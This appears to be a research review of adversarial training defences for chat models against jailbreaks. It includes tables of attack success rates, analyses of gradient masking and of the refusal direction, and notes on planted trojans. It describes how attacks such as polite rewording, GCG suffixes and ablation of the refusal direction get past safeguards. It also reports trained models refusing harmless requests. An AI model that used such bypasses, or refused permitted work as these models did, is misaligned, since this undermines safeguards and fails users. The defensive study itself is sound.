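
MixAT trains on text and embedding attacks together. It rewrites some harmful requests in persuasive language with the PAP attack, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten requests. Dékány and colleagues compared it with CAT and with training on the rewritten requests alone. The table shows some of the attack success rates they measured, in per cent. Human jailbreaks are prompts that people wrote. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of the tested attacks succeeded.

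| Model | Training | Human jailbreaks | GCG | PAP | PAIR | At least one attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 82.5 | 47.5 | 45.0 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 5.0 | 7.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 82.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 100.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 0.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 55.0 | 67.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | Rewritten requests only | 57.5 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 |
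| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 5.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

On Llama-3, CAT made GCG much less successful and nearly stopped human jailbreaks from working, but left PAIR's success rate about the same. The GCG and PAIR results alone could suggest masking, but the drop in human jailbreaks is evidence against it, because they, like PAIR, use neither gradients nor scores.

A better explanation is that PAIR writes new prompts for the model it is attacking and can find wordings unlike anything in CAT's training data. The Zephyr results support this. Training on rewritten requests without perturbing their embeddings reduced PAIR's success rate to 15%, but GCG still succeeded 55% of the time. MixAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 0% and GCG's to 12.5%, which is also GCG's success rate against CAT. The perturbations apparently provide most of the protection against suffix attacks like GCG, and the rewritten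 requests provide most of the protection against rewriting attacks like PAIR.

The last column shows that an attacker who could try every attack would succeed on 82.5% of requests to the CAT-trained Llama-3, compared with 90% before training. Successful jailbreaks still exist for most requests, but GCG finds few of them. Because GCG can only add a suffix, it would miss a successful rewording even if the gradients were perfect. Showing that masking is responsible would therefore require another search over suffixes to succeed where GCG fails. In Fu and Wang's experiments, BEAST did not do much better than GCG on any of the CAT-trained models.

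Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, also blame the training data, which they argue covers too little of the range of possible prompts. They note that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to requests that are translated or put into the past tense. They use a diffusion language model to generate more varied prompts and responses, and combine these with continuous adversarial training. They report that the resulting models are substantially more robust than those trained with earlier methods. This improvement doesn't rule out gradient masking, because more varied prompts would help even if embedding perturbations protected a model only by masking its gradients. However, masking isn't needed to explain why translated requests work.

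### Training with a single inner step

Training with a one-step inner attack can produce masking in image classifiers, and it might do the same in chat models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO using one inner step as long as the radius. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 when they used ten steps. The difference is four requests out of 40, so the two versions are about equally robust. The one-step version lost 2.5 points of accuracy on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for the ten-step version.

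This shows that protection against GCG doesn't require a thorough search for the worst perturbation. It is much weaker evidence about masking, because the one-step model was tested only against GCG. Misleading gradients would also make GCG less effective, by giving it a poor shortlist of token replacements to try.

Running PGD on the one-step Gemma model with many steps and the same radius would show whether it suffers from the catastrophic overfitting seen in image classifiers. PAIR doesn't use gradients, so running it would show whether the model's protection extends to that kind of attack.

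### Embedding attacks beyond the radius

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their trained models with embedding attacks, both within the training radius and without any limit. Within the radius, the harmful answers remained less likely in the adversarially trained models than in the original ones. Without a limit, the attack reduced the loss on the harmful answers to zero in every model. Failure of an unlimited attack is one of the standard warning signs of masking, and they conclude from its success that obfuscated gradients were not obstructing the attack.

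An attack that can move the embeddings any distance should succeed even against a model with no masking, because the attacker can replace every vector in the prompt. For example, the attacker can turn the embeddings of a harmful request into those of a request to copy out a given passage. A model that follows ordinary instructions will produce almost any text for some input, and no training can prevent this without making the model useless. The success of an unlimited attack therefore doesn't mean the defence has failed. Robustness to embedding attacks means that the attacker has to move the embeddings further, and the only way to measure it is to limit the distance.

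Researchers are suspicious of claims that a model is robust to unlimited embedding attacks. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) re-evaluated a different defence, circuit breakers, and found that its reported robustness to these attacks disappeared.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, similarly found that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods". They compared several defences, but not CAT. One was their own, which trains a model to represent harmful instructions as if they were harmless.

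They also found that the successful embeddings had almost the same length and direction as the original ones. For instance, an embedding that keeps its length and has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original has moved by only 14% of its length, which is within the range of radii that Xhonneux and colleagues used for training. The attacker could have replaced the whole prompt but changed it only slightly. An attack that succeeds at such a short distance shows a real weakness in the model, unlike one that requires replacing the request.

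Because distance did not distinguish strong attacks from weak ones, Easley and Farquhar restricted the attacker in other ways, such as making it ignore gradient values below a small threshold. With this restriction, and with every coordinate of the embeddings open to change, attacks succeeded 49% of the time against the best version of their defence for Gemma-2-9B and 95% of the time against the original model. But this test favours models with smaller gradients, even if successful perturbations are no further away. For example, dividing a model's scores by a suitable temperature could improve its result without changing its most probable answer to any prompt. Restricting distance instead avoids this problem if the search is thorough.

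The published tests of CAT cover attacks within the training radius and attacks with no distance limit, but not the distances in between. Plotting attack success against distance for the original and trained models would show how much training changed the distance to the nearest successful perturbation. If the protection is real, the curve should shift towards larger distances and still rise steadily. Masking would be more likely if success stayed low over a wide range and then jumped, or if restarting the attack from random points often found successes at shorter distances.

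### Choosing the attack after the training

In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker takes the defence into account. Zhou and Wang (2026) report in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* that the strongest attacks before a defence reacts are not necessarily the strongest afterwards. In Dékány and colleagues' results for Llama-3, human jailbreaks worked best on the original model. CAT reduced their success rate from 82.5% to 5%, but PAIR still succeeded on 70% of requests, which a test using only human jailbreaks would have missed. In Fu and Wang's experiments, GCG was the strongest attack on the original Vicuna and Mistral, but BEAST did best on the trained Vicuna and PAIR on the trained Mistral.

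Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a "simple adaptive attack" published by other researchers in 2024. It succeeded on every request to the original Phi-3-Mini and on none to the versions trained with CAT and CAPO. It failed on all 39 requests they tested on CAT-trained Zephyr. They ran it with the commands its developers recommended, so they had not adapted it to CAT. PAIR had a 40% success rate against the same CAT-trained Phi-3-Mini, so a 0% success rate can reflect the choice of attack more than the model's robustness.

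Testing only one answer per prompt can also hide risk. Zhou and Wang start the answer with different first tokens and repeatedly sample what follows each one. They find that a model that gives a safe-looking answer may still have a substantial chance of giving a harmful one when the first token is different. This would be a useful test of CAT, which trains on a single fixed refusal. A model could learn to begin with that refusal under attack but still answer the request if sampling produced a different first token.

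The success rates also depend on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that language models used as judges do not reliably measure adversarial robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their classifier had labelled several harmful answers to polite requests as safe. An error that affects all attacks equally would not change the comparison between gradient attacks and text-only ones. But if a judge recognises harmful answers less often when the prompt is a role-play story, DeepInception's apparent failure could be partly a judging error.

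### Recalibration and other missing tests

Neither Fu and Wang nor Xhonneux and colleagues report a recalibration test like the one that exposed false robustness in text classifiers. Such a test is worth running on CAT because its away term lowers the probability of a chosen harmful answer, while GCG, BEAST and GCQ all search for suffixes that raise the probability of such an answer. If training makes that probability extremely small, the attacks may fail to identify which suffixes bring them closer to success. The model might also still give a harmful answer that begins differently.

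To test this, an experimenter could search for suffixes using the trained model's scores at several temperatures, and then try the suffixes on the unmodified model. One temperature would not be enough, because the loss adds up the contributions of many tokens, and changing the temperature can change which suffix looks best even when no probability rounds to 0 or 1. Dékány and colleagues tested models at non-zero temperatures, but those temperatures affect the randomness of the model's answers, not the scores that guide an attack.

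Another check that would take little compute is to test the CAT-trained model with suffixes that work on the original model, and compare their success rate with that of direct attacks.

Researchers can also measure directly whether the gradients have become less useful to GCG. The gradient predicts how much each possible token replacement in a suffix will change the loss, and running the model gives the actual change. A 20-token suffix and Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary give about 640,000 single replacements, but a random sample of a few thousand would be enough to estimate the correlation between predicted and actual changes. Llama-2 is the best model to start with because it is the one where GCG lost most of its lead over BEAST. If the correlation fell after CAT, masking would explain part of GCG's lower success rate on Llama-2, but if it stayed the same, the smaller lead would need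 another explanation.

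## Broader refusal as an explanation

CAT trains a chat model to give one fixed refusal while an attacker perturbs the request. This may teach the model to refuse more readily in general. GCG, BEAST and PAIR would then all fail more often while the model's gradients stayed as informative as before, so a test for gradient masking would find none. The model would also refuse more harmless requests.

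### A threshold for refusal

Suppose a chat model computes a harmfulness score for each request and refuses when the score is above 3. A harmful request scores 5, an attack lowers this to 2, and the model complies. Training could stop the attack in two ways. If training lowers the threshold to 1.5, the model refuses the attacked request, but it also refuses a harmless request that scores 2, such as "Tell me how to kill a linux process". If training instead halves the attack's effect on the score, the attacked request scores 3.5, so the model refuses it under the old threshold and still answers the Linux request.

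The perturbation could produce either change, but only the lower threshold counts as broader refusal. Without a perturbation, the training loss is low once the model refuses plain harmful requests. With one, the model must also refuse requests whose embeddings the inner attack has altered to make a harmful answer likely, and a lower threshold is a simple way to achieve that. CAPO training gave almost no protection in the no-attack control, which shows that the perturbation matters but not whether it works through broader refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues do not report how often the control models refused harmless requests.

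An extreme form of broader refusal did appear in early experiments. When training pushed the away term very far, the models generally stopped answering harmless requests.

### Harmless requests phrased like harmful ones

Most of the harmful requests in CAT's training data are commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same form, including "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", and checked by hand whether each model answered. They also asked the models 5,700 MMLU exam questions in chat format and counted the answers that contained "Sorry". The usual MMLU test omits the chat format, so a model can score well on it while refusing most of what a user types. The last column of the table gives the results on PoliteHarmBench, their set of politely reworded harmful requests.

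| Model | Training | Harmless commands answered (%) | Exam questions refused | Polite harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | None | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemma | CAT | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma | CAPO | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 97.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 65 | 20 | 10 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral | None | 100 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Mistral | CAT | 100 | 20 | 15 |
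| Zephyr | None | 100 | 0 | 52.5 |
| Zephyr | CAT | 99 | 217 | 0 |
| Zephyr | R2D2 | 42.5 | 308 | 12.5 |

R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, did the most damage, producing a model that refused more than half of the harmless commands. The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it likewise refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but answered the polite version. It had evidently learned to refuse partly based on a request's grammar. GCG never succeeded against it, but politely rewording a request, which requires no search, worked for five of 40 requests.

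Refusal based on grammar could also explain why some models resist GCG much better than PAIR. GCG adds a suffix to the original command, so a model that refuses commands will refuse the whole prompt. PAIR rewrites the request and can remove the command phrasing. Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation well, since after CAT it refused 35% of harmless commands and resisted GCG but not PAIR. Mistral does not fit, because it answered every harmless command and still resisted GCG far better than PAIR.

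CAT must have taught the models something besides grammar. If they had learned only to refuse requests phrased as commands, polite harmful requests would succeed about as often after training as before. The polite requests succeeded less often on all four CAT-trained models, although the drop for Gemma was only two requests.

Which model over-refuses more depends on the test. CAT-trained Phi-3-Mini refused a third of the harmless commands but only 0.4% of the exam questions, while Zephyr answered nearly all the commands and refused 3.8% of the questions. A single set of harmless requests can therefore miss most of a model's over-refusal. The command test also has only 40 requests, so a model that answers all of them could still refuse up to about 7% of similar requests.

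Besides making models refuse more often, the training can make their answers worse. Gemma answered every harmless command after CAT, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates answer quality out of ten, fell from 5.8 to 4.6. Mistral's fell from 6.7 to 5.8.

### Whether robustness and lost usefulness rise together

The table compares the drop in win rate, a judge model's measure of usefulness, with the relative drop in the average success rate of Fu and Wang's six attacks.

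| Model | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after CAT (%) | Fall in attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 90 |
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 77 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 42 |

Protection and loss of win rate tend to rise together. The three models that gained the most protection also lost the most win rate, and the rank correlation across all six models is 0.83. Qwen2.5 is the exception, since it lost only 14 points of win rate while attacks on it became 77% less successful.

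The same trade-off appears within a single model. Among the six Vicuna models that Fu and Wang trained with different strengths of the ER-CAT penalty, the order by win rate exactly matches the order by GCG's success rate:

| Win rate (%) | 57.2 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 68.3 | 70.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG success (%) | 12.0 | 13.8 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 30.0 |

If the two measures were unrelated, six runs would show a relationship this strong, in either direction, about once in 360 times. The pattern for Qwen2.5 is similar but weaker. Still, the most useful of these Vicuna models kept 91% of the original's win rate, and GCG succeeded against it about a third as often as against the original.

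Xhonneux and colleagues plotted trade-off curves for Gemma trained with CAPO, where a smaller β requires higher odds of refusal. As β rose from 0 to 0.5, the loss that GCG achieved fell from 6.1 to 0.8, so the harmful answer became more likely, while the MMLU score rose from about 25% to 38%. The most robust model on this curve, at β = 0, therefore did about as well as guessing on MMLU's four-option questions.

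The curve for the radius ε is even steeper. At one end, the GCG loss is about 14.9 and the MMLU score is zero, which is worse than guessing, so the model had presumably stopped producing answers in the required form. At the other end, the loss is near zero and the score is 39%, the same as for the original Gemma. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of which end has the larger radius. A usable middle ground exists, since the main CAPO model, with ε = 0.1, scored 37.5% and was much more robust than the original.

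Broader refusal would produce trade-offs like these, but so would shrinkage, because a model that responds less to its input should also give worse answers. Win rate can't distinguish between the two explanations. If every refusal counted as a loss and refusals were the only change, Mistral would have to refuse about 83% of ordinary requests to account for its drop in win rate. Fu and Wang do not report refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues' Mistral model refused far fewer, but the two groups used different versions and settings.

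### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the vectors in the network's hidden layers instead of the embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They argue that these layers represent concepts more abstractly, so perturbing them can trigger failures that would be hard to trigger through the input.

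Casper and colleagues trained a DeBERTa classifier to detect descriptions of people being injured. Before the adversarial training, they planted eight trojans, which are inputs that make a model misbehave because someone tampered with its training data. They then perturbed either the embeddings or the third of 24 hidden layers, with various limits on the size of the perturbation, and measured the area under the curve that plots accuracy on ordinary texts against robustness. Compared with perturbing the embeddings, perturbing the hidden layer (LAT) gave a 1.1% greater improvement against adversarial texts written by people and a 1.0% greater improvement in removing trojans. These differences are small, and broader refusal can't explain them because the classifier doesn't refuse requests.

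Casper and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on desirable text only, with no loss that specifically rewards refusal, and measured how much undesirable text it forgot. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs hidden layers, matched or beat embedding perturbations. LAT removed trojans better with one dataset, while embedding perturbations did better with the other, and some settings of both methods entrenched the trojans further. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues tested them, but perturbed the embeddings and hidden layers together.

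### The refusal direction

The harmfulness score in the threshold example has a rough counterpart inside real chat models. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's hidden vectors. One estimates it by averaging the hidden vectors at the end of many harmful requests, doing the same for harmless ones, and subtracting:

r = mean h(harmful) − mean h(harmless)

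If r̂ is this vector scaled to length 1, then r̂·h measures how far a request lies along the direction. Replacing h with h − r̂(r̂·h) removes the part of h along that direction, and the model then complies with many requests it would otherwise refuse.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) examined how attacks affect this direction in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Successful prompts from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks all shifted the hidden vectors against the refusal direction much more than expected by chance. When the researchers reset the component along r̂ to its average for unaltered harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. Attacks as different as GCG and PAIR thus seem to succeed partly by reducing this component.

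Yu and colleagues also conclude that removing the direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could make. They base this on the finding that vectors from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random vectors of equal length. This is weak evidence, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always does little damage.

They used the finding to build ReFAT, a method that trains the model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its hidden vectors part of the time. It needs no gradient search to find a perturbation. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker removed the direction.

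| Model | No further training | Refusal training | CAT | ReFAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

CAT-trained models still depend heavily on the refusal direction. On Gemma, plain refusal training reduced that dependence more than CAT did. But CAT and ReFAT were about equally effective against GCG, with attack success rates between 12% and 20% on all three models. Embedding perturbations are evidently one of several ways to keep a model refusing under a suffix attack, but they teach it little about recognising harm by other means.

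In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how training changes the refusal direction itself. They trained Llama-2-7B with perturbations of either the embeddings or the fourth hidden layer, using Casper and colleagues' method. They then removed a refusal direction from each model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused. The columns show which model the direction came from.

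| Model under attack | Its own direction (%) | Original model's direction (%) | LAT model's direction (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

The first column probably overstates how much embedding perturbations made refusal more robust, because an attacker can choose any direction. The direction from the LAT model reduced refusals to 13.7%, only three points above the original model under the same attack. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference could be chance. Embedding training seems mainly to have made the direction harder to estimate from the model's own vectors, and to have had little effect on how much the model relied on it.

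Abbas and colleagues also measured how concentrated the differences between harmful and harmless requests were. A single direction accounted for 49% of the variance in the original model and 44% after embedding training. After LAT, the first direction accounted for 54% and the second for 20%, compared with about 5% for the second direction in the other two models. Embedding training thus left the structure mostly unchanged. The experiment tested only one model, and its training method lacked CAT's refusal loss, so CAT may change the representation more.

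### Equal refusal rates and unequal robustness

If a lower threshold were the whole explanation, two models that refuse harmless requests equally often should be about equally easy to attack. Yu and colleagues provide nearly this comparison. They trained models with CAT and with ordinary refusal training, and tested both on 100 harmless requests from XSTest, a collection of requests that sound dangerous but are not. The other columns give the success rates of unmodified harmful requests and of three attacks.

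| Model | Training | XSTest requests answered (%) | No attack (%) | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Human jailbreaks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 97.2 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 96.4 | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 96.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 89.2 | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 26.2 |
| Gemma-7B | Refusal training | 88.4 | 5.1 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 9.9 |
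| Gemma-7B | CAT | 87.9 | 4.4 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 92.4 | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 88.4 | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 83.6 | 9.7 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 10.1 |

Llama-3 and Gemma answered harmless requests at almost the same rate after CAT as after refusal training, but GCG and PAIR succeeded much less often after CAT. Without an attack, the CAT-trained Llama-3 even complied with slightly more harmful requests than the refusal-trained one. Since it was no readier to refuse in general, a lower threshold for refusing cannot explain why it was harder to attack.

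Mistral's results are less clear. After CAT, it refused about five more of every 100 harmless requests than after refusal training, so broader refusal may explain some of its resistance to GCG. PAIR worked about as well after CAT as after refusal training, so the perturbations added little or no protection against rewritten prompts.

Refusal training alone accounts for nearly all of the protection against human jailbreaks. Gradient masking cannot explain why fixed prompts such as DeepInception's story fail, but the refusal training that accompanies the perturbations may. These failures are therefore weaker evidence that the perturbations themselves do more than mask gradients. PAIR's lower success rate on Llama-3 and Gemma is better evidence of this.

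The comparison used 100 harmless requests, so each rate is uncertain by two or three points. CAT also has an away term, which Yu and colleagues' refusal training lacks, so some of CAT's advantage may come from that term. Sheshadri and colleagues' refusal training, which includes an away term, protected Llama-3-8B against GCG without any perturbation, though not against PAIR.

Easley and Farquhar show that a model can become more robust without refusing more harmless requests. They attacked Gemma-2-9B with PEZ, which searches for harmful prompts by gradient descent on embeddings and converts the result to tokens. With the stronger version of their defence, PEZ's success rate fell from 57.1% to 1.5%, and the model refused none of the harmless test requests. Their method does not use CAT, so this result does not show that CAT also avoids extra refusals.

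### An experiment with matched models

A cleaner test would train copies of one model on the same data with the same toward, away and utility terms. One group would have no perturbations, another random perturbations, and a third adversarial perturbations of the same length as the random ones. Varying the weight of the toward term within each group would produce models with a range of refusal rates. If broader refusal fully explained the robustness, plotting attack success against the refusal rate on harmless requests would give the same curve for all three groups. If the adversarial group's curve were lower, the gap would show how much adversarial perturbations reduce attack success at the same refusal rate.

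A quicker version of the test uses the refusal direction. Adding this direction to a model's hidden vectors makes the model refuse more, so an experimenter could add more of it to the model trained without perturbations until that model refuses as many harmless requests as the CAT-trained one. Any remaining difference in robustness between the two models could not come from a lower threshold along that direction.

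The harmless requests should include commands, polite questions, ordinary conversation and requests that merely sound dangerous, and the models should have matching refusal rates on each kind. Otherwise a pair like Phi-3-Mini and Zephyr could have the same average refusal rate while refusing quite different things. The test sets would also have to be much larger than those used so far. Reliably distinguishing a 5% refusal rate from a 7% one takes about 2,200 requests per model if each model receives a separate sample, and somewhat fewer if all the models receive the same requests.
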